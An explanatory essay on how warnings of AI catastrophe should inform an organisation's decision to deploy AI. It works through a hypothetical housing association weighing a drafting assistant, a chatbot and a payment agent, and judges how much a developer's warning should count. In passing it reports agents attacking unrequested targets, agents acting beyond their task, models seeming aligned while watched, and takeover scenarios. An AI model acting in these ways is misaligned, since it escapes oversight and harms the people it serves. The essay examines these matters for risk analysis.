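# How warnings of AI catastrophe should inform an organisation's decision to deploy AI

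## What AI developers have warned of, and who has to decide

The AI systems that draft letters, answer customers' questions and write software run on models, which are very large computer programs that learn their abilities from text and other data. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind.

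Almost everyone else who uses AI at work buys or licenses it. A deploying organisation, such as a hospital, charity or council, puts a bought or licensed AI system to work but did not build the model. It cannot see how the developer trained the model and has almost no say in what the developer trains next. It does control its own deployment, which means one AI system in one use, along with the data, permissions, users and safeguards that go with it. The same model can run in many deployments that have little else in common. It may only produce text for a person to read, or it may run as an agent, a system that also takes actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records.

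The heads of frontier AI developers have said publicly for some years that the technology they sell could end in disaster. Much of what they say concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worldwide economic breakdown. The extreme case is an extinction warning, a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all people. Draft legislation covers much smaller harms. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes a bill that Anthropic pitched in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, which is harm that one bad fire at a chemical plant could cause.

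Most people who have to decide whether to deploy an AI system have no AI researchers on staff and cannot check warnings of AI catastrophe themselves. They can at least find out who said what, what the speakers wanted done about it, and who the speakers thought should do it.

### The warnings, May 2023 to November 2026

The best-known extinction warning is a single sentence. On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The signatories included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; and Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist often called a godfather of AI. The sentence only ranks problems, with no proposed measure and no indication of who should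 act. An open letter two months earlier, with more than 1,000 signatures, was much more specific, calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months.

OpenAI proposed its own remedies in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published eight days before the one-sentence statement. Superintelligence here means future AI far more capable than people. OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing a limit on how fast capability could grow each year. It also wanted an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and more research on how to make superintelligence safe. It excluded the products then on sale from these proposals, writing that their risks "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies". OpenAI was therefore telling customers in 2023 that the alarm concerned future systems.

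That assurance is now out of date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently as agents, or to deceive or mount cyberattacks to any significant degree, and that this has since changed completely (Amodei, 2026). Whatever one makes of the rest of the essay, OpenAI's 2023 scoping is a poor basis for buying a system in late 2026.

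The essay came out in September 2026, a month with many warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post that accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend), then publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios does not report that either man asked anyone for a remedy.

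Figures like Hubinger's are known as "p(doom)", but they do not all refer to the same event. Hinton's 10% to 20% is for human extinction. Dario Amodei's 25%, as Axios gives it, is for things going "really, really badly", which could leave most people alive. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, puts Amodei's range at 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. A manager who reads one of these percentages should check which event it refers to. All of them are estimates for AI as a whole, not for a particular product in a particular office.

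Amodei's September essay is closer to a warning of catastrophe than of extinction. He worried that recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

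He proposed three steps for pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting it. First, each frontier developer should give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for rivals. Second, developers in democratic countries should agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

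Altman agreed within days. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises his posts, in which he first told the other labs that they should not wait for legislation before acting. He gave the example of OpenAI's practice of writing a "safety case" before any training run likely to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. He mainly wanted government to help with international coordination.

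On 23 September Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. Amodei said badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Borenstein and Peltz's Associated Press report, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both asked states to act. Amodei wanted an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing and for loss of control and misuse. Altman asked that nobody train an AI system without a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, represented the government with the most power over both companies,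 and he said worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global governance.

Anthropic's next warning went to investors. On 26 October it made public its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares. Anthropic wrote that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that this concern exists inside the company too. Nolan cites a related passage warning that increasingly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". He also cites a warning that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic listed these as risk factors without asking investors to act on them, and left investors to decide what the shares were worth given those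 risks.

The most detailed proposals came on 30 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. He named five principles, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* between them fill in what each would require:

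1. Risk assessment. A developer would have to assess a model's risks before selling it, and also before training it or using it in-house.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with employee-like access would check the developer's safety controls from within.
4. Speed limits on self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
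5. Pacing the frontier. Regulators could stop the training or release of a model above set capability thresholds if its safeguards had not kept up.

Amodei addressed all this to the US Congress. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he also asked Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. He again rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Some legislators want much stricter rules. Common Dreams notes that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. That bill, too, would regulate the people who build AI.

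Anthropic, meanwhile, took some steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will try waiting 14 days before using any model that "advances the frontier" to research how to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. La Nación adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

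The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while holding that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they called on the other leading developers to make the same commitment. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a mechanism in which developers would agree on thresholds and have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. To compare models on a common scale, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside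 other tests. It wanted shared standards because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage, as OpenAI said it had found when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

### What the developers ask of their customers

The people who made these requests wanted other developers, Congress, or the governments on the Security Council to act. None of the requests was addressed to customers, such as a hospital deciding whether to delay a purchase or a charity deciding whether to keep AI away from its email.

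The documents do mention customers in other roles. In his November essay, Amodei writes that recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice can push rival companies to copy it, and that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers". He is describing market pressure and doesn't tell customers what to do. In the prospectus, Anthropic lists as a business risk that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protections in their contracts. According to Nolan, the cause it had in mind was its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

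OpenAI has gone further and encouraged use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from early 2023, the company said that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", but also that wider use of AI would generally do good and that it wanted to encourage it. The two positions are compatible. OpenAI argued that releasing successively stronger systems gives people and institutions time to learn what the technology does and to put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. On that view, a customer who adopts AI early is, if anything, helping.

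A deploying organisation should infer little from the developers' silence, in either direction. A developer that believes the danger lies in how fast companies train new models, and with what precautions, has no particular reason to address customers. A developer that simply wants to keep selling would also stay quiet. Their silence does not mean that they have found present-day products safe in every use.

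It also leaves a gap that the proposed laws would not fill. Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend on the choices of "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it", and his five principles follow that division. Each would bind a developer or empower a regulator, and nearly all the work would be finished before a customer signed a contract. Even if Congress enacted all five, someone in each organisation deploying AI would still have to decide which records the system may read, whether it may send anything without a person checking it first, and who is accountable for the result.

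Amodei does have a view on that last point. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a long commentary published in a personal newsletter, thezvi quotes him as saying that new regulation should not weaken existing liability law, and that responsibility for harm should be "apportioned based on fault". He was talking about AI companies. But if courts divide responsibility by fault, an organisation that was careless about the permissions it gave a system could plausibly be held partly responsible.

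Developers' voluntary measures affect their customers only marginally. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. For an organisation already using an older model, such a pause delays the next upgrade. The organisation still has to decide whether to connect the model it already has to its payments system.

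### A housing association with three deployments to consider

A hypothetical British housing association, a not-for-profit landlord that lets homes at below-market rents, can illustrate that choice. It has 400 staff, including a small IT team that looks after software bought from suppliers, and nobody there has ever trained an AI model. The association's records hold tenants' names, rent accounts and repair histories, as well as more sensitive details, such as that a tenant uses a wheelchair or that a former partner must never learn a tenant's new address.

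The board is weighing three deployments. We assume all three use the same model from a frontier developer, so any difference between them comes from how the association uses it.

Deployment A is a drafting assistant. A housing officer types in a few facts, or pastes in a tenant's complaint, and gets back a draft reply. The officer corrects it and sends it from their own mailbox. The assistant has no access to other systems, so it receives only what staff choose to give it.

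Deployment B is a chatbot on the association's website that answers tenants' enquiries directly. It can read tenants' records but cannot change them. A tenant who asks when the plumber is coming or how much rent they owe gets an answer that no employee has seen.

Deployment C is a back-office agent with permission to send email in the association's name, change records and make payments. When a contractor's invoice arrives, the agent finds the matching repair, marks the job complete, pays the bill and writes to the tenant. If it has the wrong invoice, it may have made the payment before anyone checks.

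The finance director expects most of the savings to come from C. One board member has read about Hubinger's 10% and wants the association to refuse all three.

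## The steps from a general warning to a decision about one deployment

The board member who wants the housing association to refuse all three deployments has a premise, Hubinger's 10%, and a conclusion. Several other claims have to hold in between. In full, the argument would go like this:

1. Some AI systems may cause a catastrophe, with a probability high enough to be worth acting on.
2. This deployment uses such a system, or shares the property that makes such systems dangerous, or helps to bring them about.
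3. Deploying it therefore adds to the danger, or lets harm reach the organisation and the people it serves.
4. The organisation has an option that reduces the added danger or the harm. It can refuse the deployment, delay it, narrow it, guard it or change supplier.
5. The reduction is worth more than the benefit the organisation gives up to get it.

If all five hold, the warning gives the association a reason not to switch the system on as planned. Otherwise it doesn't, though the association may still have ordinary grounds for caution, such as data protection law.

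Premise 3 combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is about contribution, or how much the association's own choice raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The second is about exposure, or how harm from AI systems can reach the association and its tenants. A board can accept the claim about exposure and still reject premise 1, because an AI agent that pays the wrong people does damage even if AI never kills anyone. This is why people who think warnings of extinction are nonsense often give businesses much the same advice as people who take them seriously.

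Premise 1 alone does not settle whether to deploy. Jacob Coxon called for more coordination among AI companies and raised the possibility of temporary limits on new capabilities, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Forlini (2026) was therefore a little harsh to complain, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, that Coxon's resignation post never explains what anyone is supposed to do about the danger. However, a housing association cannot carry out either of Coxon's proposals.

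A warning that gave a higher probability of catastrophe would not help an organisation decide whether to deploy a particular system. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among the most pessimistic in the field. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The institute asks for an aggressive policy response. Someone could agree with all of this and still not know whether to let a housing officer use an AI drafting assistant.

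In *AI kommer inte döda oss* ("AI won't kill us"), a Swedish business columnist for Dagens PS describes managers who reason that they should wait if the technology is dangerous, and wait even longer if it is a bluff. Since they would wait either way, their decision must rest on something other than whether the technology is dangerous. Their reason may be the one given by a reader of the column, who wrote that it isn't good to be first.

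### The three deployments and premise 2

A deployment can satisfy premise 2 by using a system that might itself cause a catastrophe. A, B and C all run on the same model, so either all three satisfy the premise this way or none does. The people raising the alarm mostly think current models are not that dangerous. Coxon told CNN that there is no extinction risk at the moment because today's models are not intelligent enough to outwit people to that degree, according to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć*. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low".

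The board should not rely too heavily on this answer. Coxon's worst case for current models was that they might break in somewhere and do major damage to infrastructure, which is far less than extinction but still serious. The answer may also go out of date quickly. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks that runaway AI models acting together might try to bring down a government as soon as 2027, and might succeed (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He may well be wrong about the date, but a supplier can replace the model behind a product several times during one contract, so the association would have to ask the question again each time.

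A deployment can also satisfy premise 2 by sharing the property that makes the feared systems dangerous, and the three deployments differ in this respect. Amodei's September essay concentrated on AI that improves itself and on swarms of agents with bad aims. Dennis Yap, who founded a Singapore start-up that makes fact-checking software, listed autonomous hacking, the design of biological weapons and self-improvement in The Straits Times' *Instead of speculating if AI will end mankind*. A landlord's software does not need to do any of these things. The behaviour that reporters call going rogue is more relevant. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, defines it as taking action beyond the assigned task, which a system can do only if it has some means of acting. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* contrasts an AI that only answers questions with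 an agent that can browse the internet, run code and use software with little supervision. The agent has many more opportunities to do something its makers did not foresee.

The drafting assistant, A, has no such means. It can write a bad letter, but the letter goes out only if an officer carelessly sends it without correcting it.

The landlord's chatbot, B, can read records and reply. A violent former partner could pose as a tenant and get a woman's new address from it, and she could die. This risk should worry the board much more than anything A might do. But a badly designed web portal with no AI in it could leak the same address, and Hubinger's 10% does not affect the likelihood of the leak. B has the dangerous property only to a small degree, because it might open or reveal a record outside its authorised scope but cannot alter anything.

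The back-office agent, C, does share it, because C can act and may finish before anyone checks. But C operates on a much smaller scale than the feared swarms and has no reason to access other people's computers. Premise 2 establishes only that C could exceed its task, and we would need evidence to know whether agents in ordinary offices actually do.

The last way a deployment can satisfy premise 2 is by helping to bring about dangerous systems. All three deployments send money to a frontier developer, and a pound spent on the harmless drafting assistant contributes as much as a pound spent on the agent. If the money matters at all, the board should rank the deployments by how much each pays the developer.

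### Two mistakes about what "AI" refers to

One mistake people tend to make when they skip premise 2 is to conclude that a drafting tool is deadly because "AI" is. In *Enjoying your AI?*, a column for human resources managers, Dobson (2026) describes using AI every day for interview preparation, poll suggestions and quick summaries, and checking its accuracy every time. She then says her much bigger worry is that "it will lead to the end of the world". She is entitled to that worry as a citizen, but "it" now refers to an entire technology, including systems that nobody has built, rather than the program that suggests her polls. A manager who doesn't notice this change might stop using AI for summaries.

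A useful check is to replace the word "AI" in a warning with the name of the product. Hubinger never said "We earnestly believe the drafting assistant could kill all humans" and, given his view of current models, would presumably deny it. An OpenAI researcher who is himself extremely concerned makes the general point in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, where he calls AI a "suitcase word" and notes that things people once called AI have often matured into limited and plainly harmless technology, while people began using the name for something newer and less well understood. However, the check can't sort deployments A and C into safe and dangerous technologies, because both run on the same model. They differ in what the association lets them do.

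Other people wrongly conclude that the warnings must be false because the tool is harmless. Suppose the housing officers use A for a year and the worst thing it does is get a date wrong. They may well decide that Coxon was being hysterical. But his warning concerned later and more capable systems, so anyone would expect a year like this whether he was right or wrong. The experience is good evidence about A and almost no evidence about premise 1. The OpenAI researcher would discount it even further, because he thinks models are getting better at recognising when people are watching them, and so "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

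Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, comes close to this mistake. He says the world will "almost certainly not end", and that incidents will occur as they have for the last 30 years or so while "the world will keep turning". His forecast may be correct, but business software of the last thirty years included no system of the kind Coxon had in mind, so that record is weak evidence for it.

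One can reject premise 1 without making this mistake. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 as an absurd fantasy. He also insists that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks, so his argument does not depend on the tools being harmless.

### What 10% in ten years means for one landlord

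The remaining mistake is to treat the probability that AI causes a global catastrophe as the probability that this deployment ends in disaster. The board member hears "10%" and thinks that buying the system carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

It helps to convert the figure first. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same each year, and call it *q*. The chance of getting through ten years is then (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself ten times, and Hubinger's estimate puts that at 90%. Solving for *q* gives 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Simply dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for any board meeting. (Hubinger actually said more than 10%, so this is the bottom of his range.)

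The time span matters as much as the percentage. According to Bensinger and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton once offered 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number to give governments. That is about 0.5% a year, half the yearly rate implied by Hubinger's 10%.

There is also little reason to think that the yearly chance is constant. Coxon puts the present risk of extinction at nil but expects the risk to begin soon. If the risk were zero for five years and then level for the next five, a 10% total would require about 2.1% a year in those last five years. The risk also depends on what people do. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and hopes they will do better. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports Amodei's objection that a fixed percentage makes the danger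 sound like "a roll of the dice", when it could be very low or higher than the quoted figure depending on the path that industry and governments take. The 1% is therefore an average over a decade and should not be read as a forecast for next year.

Suppose the association is considering a three-year contract for A. At Hubinger's rate, the chance of extinction over those three years is about 3.1% whether or not the association signs. Write *p* for the chance without the deployment and *p* + *c* for the chance with it, so that *c* is the deployment's contribution. The board can affect only *c*, and Hubinger's estimate contains no information about *c*. If *c* is zero, the case for refusing A would be no stronger even if he raised his estimate to 90%.

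Buying a drafting assistant does not change a landlord's exposure to extinction, so that exposure is no reason for or against buying it. If AI kills everyone, the tenants die either way. Deployment can, however, affect how well a landlord copes with a smaller disaster. Amodei worries about a botnet taking over the internet. If something like that took C offline for a month, a landlord whose staff still knew how to pay a plumber by hand would cope better than one whose staff had forgotten. But how badly the association would suffer depends on its own arrangements, so it cannot be worked out from an estimate of the risk to the world.

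Using an estimate of global AI risk for a single deployment can also make that deployment look too safe. Suppose C handles 5,000 invoices a year and wrongly pays one in every 10,000. Both figures are made up, and many human offices have a higher error rate. The chance of at least one wrong payment in a year would be about 39%. A finance director who had written down 1% as "the AI risk" would have greatly underestimated the one risk that the association could have measured itself.

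### The advice that businesses received in September 2026

Coxon's post prompted a lot of advice to companies, nearly all of it to carry on and tighten their controls. The advisers reached that conclusion from different premises, so they disagreed more than their similar advice suggests.

Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, in effect denied premise 2. He told The Straits Times that nobody can verify systems that do not exist yet, and that a business "cannot plan around it either way". He thought organisations should ask whether anyone had tested the system they were buying, and said most cannot tell. He also made a claim about exposure, that the biggest risk was companies deploying agents faster than they put controls around them.

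Zhang is right that the association cannot inspect a model from 2028, and that is a good reply to the board member who wants to refuse A. But it is a poor reason to sign a three-year contract for C, which may well commit the association to models that nobody has trained. Businesses already plan around things that don't exist yet, including next year's interest rates and laws still in draft. The board can do the same by keeping the contract short, or by insisting on notice before the supplier changes the model.

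Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, offered advice that does not depend on anyone's view of extinction. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), she argued that organisations should build safety into the risk tier of each use and add their own protections while regulators catch up. She also suggested an independent assessment during procurement. In terms of the five premises, she considers the particular use at premise 2 and recommends action at premise 4. A would get a light check and C a heavy one, which seems right for exposure. Her tiers would not account for contribution, since a drafting assistant in the lowest tier still earns money for the developer.

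Kornutick also asked whether companies need frontier models for everything. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (2026) lists among its key points the advice that many enterprises use cheaper, less capable models for now. That would mean narrowing a deployment or changing supplier, and A might lose very little by it, since a weaker model may be able to draft a letter about a boiler just as well.

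Few of the advisers favoured refusal. Ramy Rahman, an engineer at the software company ArmorCode, said in IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology* that companies need not stop using the models altogether, partly because staff would resist a total shutdown. Card told ITPro that people in most organisations are probably using these systems already, with or without permission. Both points count against refusal at premise 4. If the board bans A and housing officers respond by pasting tenants' complaints into personal accounts, the ban has increased the association's exposure. Some of the advisers, however, have an interest in telling customers to add controls. Eric Kong, who warned in The Straits Times that ungoverned agents can acquire excessive privileges, works for the cybersecurity firm SailPoint. He may still be right, but a board should expect someone in his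 position to recommend more governance rather than less AI.

People who would abstain from AI on principle rely on the other half of premise 3. They can accept that A is harmless in itself, because their objection is that buying it helps a developer build something worse. Exposure gives no reason to refuse A, so the board member who wants to refuse all three deployments has to make the same argument, and his case depends entirely on the size of *c*.

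Others would leave the whole judgement to developers or regulators. They may accept premise 1, but they doubt that a customer has any useful option at premise 4. This is reasonable where the danger lies inside the model, which a landlord cannot examine, but it has problems as a general policy. Kashyap Kompella, founder of the research firm RPA2AI, told TechTarget that asking AI companies to regulate themselves is not the answer, because they compete with each other. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further, telling IT Brew that the companies' calls for pacing and outside checks were closer to shedding responsibility than taking it. Regulators have no commercial stake, but they are slow, and even the rules Amodei has proposed would leave the association to decide C's permissions.

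### Authority over a release and authority over an action

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, separates two decisions that public debate tends to merge, and gives the final say over each to different bodies. The developer and other "upstream" authorities decide whether to release a model at all, or give it access to dangerous tools, because they see evidence of catastrophic capability first. The deploying organisation, which knows the local facts and answers for the result, decides whether a particular action may go ahead inside it, such as sending a file to an outside firm. Where an action raises both kinds of concern, Wang wants control at both levels.

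The case for the second half is strong. When C proposes to pay a contractor £4,000, the developer can at most see a model calling a payment tool. The developer does not know whether the contractor is on the approved list, whether anyone has inspected the repair, or whether a payment of that size needs a second signature. Wang calls the danger of letting developers decide such things "authority without consequence". Public guidance mostly supports the second half too. Wang compares frameworks from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that even the EU's, which focuses most on developers, requires deploying organisations to oversee and monitor a system and keep its logs.

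Wang scores the two arrangements on six criteria, and control by the deploying organisation scores higher on five. This tally deserves little weight because the scores are Wang's own judgements, and Wang admits to a possible bias, being close to the governance design the paper favours. Developers score higher only on the ability to see frontier risk, which matters most to someone frightened by an extinction warning.

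There is also a tension in Wang's reasoning. Wang's main argument for giving authority to the deploying organisation is that whoever bears the consequences should decide. Since everyone bears the consequences of a catastrophe, that principle would give the decision to release a dangerous model to some public body, and the developer would have no special claim to it. Wang instead gives it to the developer, because developers know more. That is a good reason to make developers disclose what they find, but a weaker reason to let them decide.

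To use its authority over C sensibly, the association also needs to know how the model tends to fail, and it has nobody who could find out. Wang answers this objection by saying that developers should provide better warnings and test results, but also reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. In an IBM survey that Wang cites, two-thirds of technology chiefs were already accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. For now, the association would have to use its authority with only partial knowledge of how the model fails, which is a reason to grant C fewer permissions than it would give an employee it could get to know.

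Authority over each action also depends on somebody deciding whether to take it. The finance director likes C because nobody would have to. If C pays invoices without asking, the association will have made its decision months earlier, when it set the payment limit and chose which accounts C could access. Wang partly addresses this by asking whether a review holds an action back or is only advisory. A small landlord will exercise most of the authority Wang describes in the afternoon it spends setting permissions.

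The decision to buy fits neither of Wang's categories, because the association neither releases a model nor approves an action when it signs for A. Yet buying is the only decision the abstainers care about. Wang can tell the board who should control C once it is running. Whether the association should buy from a frontier developer at all depends on *c*, which the board cannot get from Wang's paper or Hubinger's percentage.

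## How far to believe a warning from the company that sells the product

The housing association's board has heard premise 1, that AI may cause a catastrophe, mainly from people who sell AI. The finance director therefore suspects that the warnings are advertising. The board member who wants to refuse all three deployments thinks no company would say such things about its own product unless they were true.

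AI developers see what a model can do months before anyone else, but they also gain or lose billions depending on what customers, investors and legislators believe about it. It is therefore sensible to listen to their warnings, and then ask what besides real danger could explain them.

### Why a developer might warn about its own product

The simplest explanation is that the developers believe their own warnings. Amodei dates his work on the risks of AI to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. According to The State of AI, a small news site, Jacob Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, though hard to protect while competitors kept moving. He had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, so he had little reason to flatter it. Sincere people can still be wrong, however. Anthropic attracts recruits who already worry about AI, and colleagues who share a worry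 tend to confirm it for one another.

The finance director's suspicion is reasonable too. Anyone who says that a model might soon take over the internet is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which is what customers pay for. The State of AI describes existential risk as an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic over the past five years, because talking about it made the company stand out as the careful one. The blogger at Tech Trenches, a site very hostile to Anthropic, lists a series of warnings and notes that every one in 2026 came close to a product launch or a fundraising event. He admits he cannot prove that the timing was deliberate. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many of these events. Its two pacing essays came out on 12 September and 30 November. Between those dates it released new models on 22 September and 9 November, published its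 prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. An essay published on any day in that period would have fallen within 17 days of one of these events.

A third motive is a wish for rules that burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, has accused Anthropic of this. The Tech Trenches blogger offers some support for the charge. A company that has raised $81 billion can easily bear the expense of government testing, resident evaluators and a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, while a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier would face the same expense with a fraction of the money. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt, and a speed limit would presumably hold back the fastest developers most.

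The draft bill that Anthropic pitched to legislators in October also does not fit the charge well. It would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a model, which would have put little burden on start-ups. The draft is harder to reconcile with the view that Anthropic is sincere, because it proposed much less than Amodei called for in public six weeks later. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, including, critics said, parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy lead soon promised to revise the override provision.

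The remaining explanation, at least for warnings in the prospectus, is legal liability. American companies must disclose the risks to their business when they sell shares, and investors may sue over a risk that the company knew about and left out. Hardly anyone sues because a listed risk failed to materialise. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how Anthropic's lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Hubinger had already published his estimate by then, so leaving the subject out would have been legally risky.

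*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, against 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Some reporters emphasised this length, but companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) supports him. Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to only 15,600, but the list from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400.

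### How much a warning should move the board

All these motives would produce warnings even if there were no danger, so a warning's value as evidence depends on how much more likely we would be to hear it if the danger were real than if it were not. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second.

Suppose the board initially puts the chance that the danger is real at 5%. Out of 1,000 worlds that look the same to the board, the danger would then be real in 50. Suppose also that developers publish warnings in 90% of the dangerous worlds and, because warnings help with sales and lawsuits, in 60% of the safe ones. That makes 45 dangerous worlds with a warning and 570 safe ones. A board that hears a warning should therefore put the chance of real danger at 45 out of 615, or about 7%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a warning is in a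 dangerous world than in a safe one, is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5.

If an act required such a large sacrifice that developers would do it in only half of the dangerous worlds and a tenth of the safe ones, it would occur in 25 dangerous worlds and 95 safe ones. The probability of danger given the act would be 25 out of 120, or about 21%. The act is five times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Developers would do it less often than they publish warnings, even when the danger is real, but it is much better evidence when they do.

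The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying the 1 by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives 1.5 to 19, which is the same 7% as before, and multiplying it by a ratio of 5 gives 5 to 19, which is the same 21%. All the inputs are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones.

The multiplication is valid only for independent pieces of evidence. A board that heard five warnings from Anthropic in one autumn, and multiplied by 1.5 each time, would end up at about 29%. But the same few executives issued all five under the same pressures, so the last four add very little. A warning from a rival such as OpenAI adds slightly more, though OpenAI also sells models and so shares some of Anthropic's motives.

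### What the developers have given up

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. The largest sacrifice on record is probably Mythos, a model that the company held back from February to June 2026 and described in April as too dangerous for the public. Amodei later estimated on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this. A company that only wanted to sound responsible could have done so while giving up much less. The precaution worked imperfectly, however, because an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

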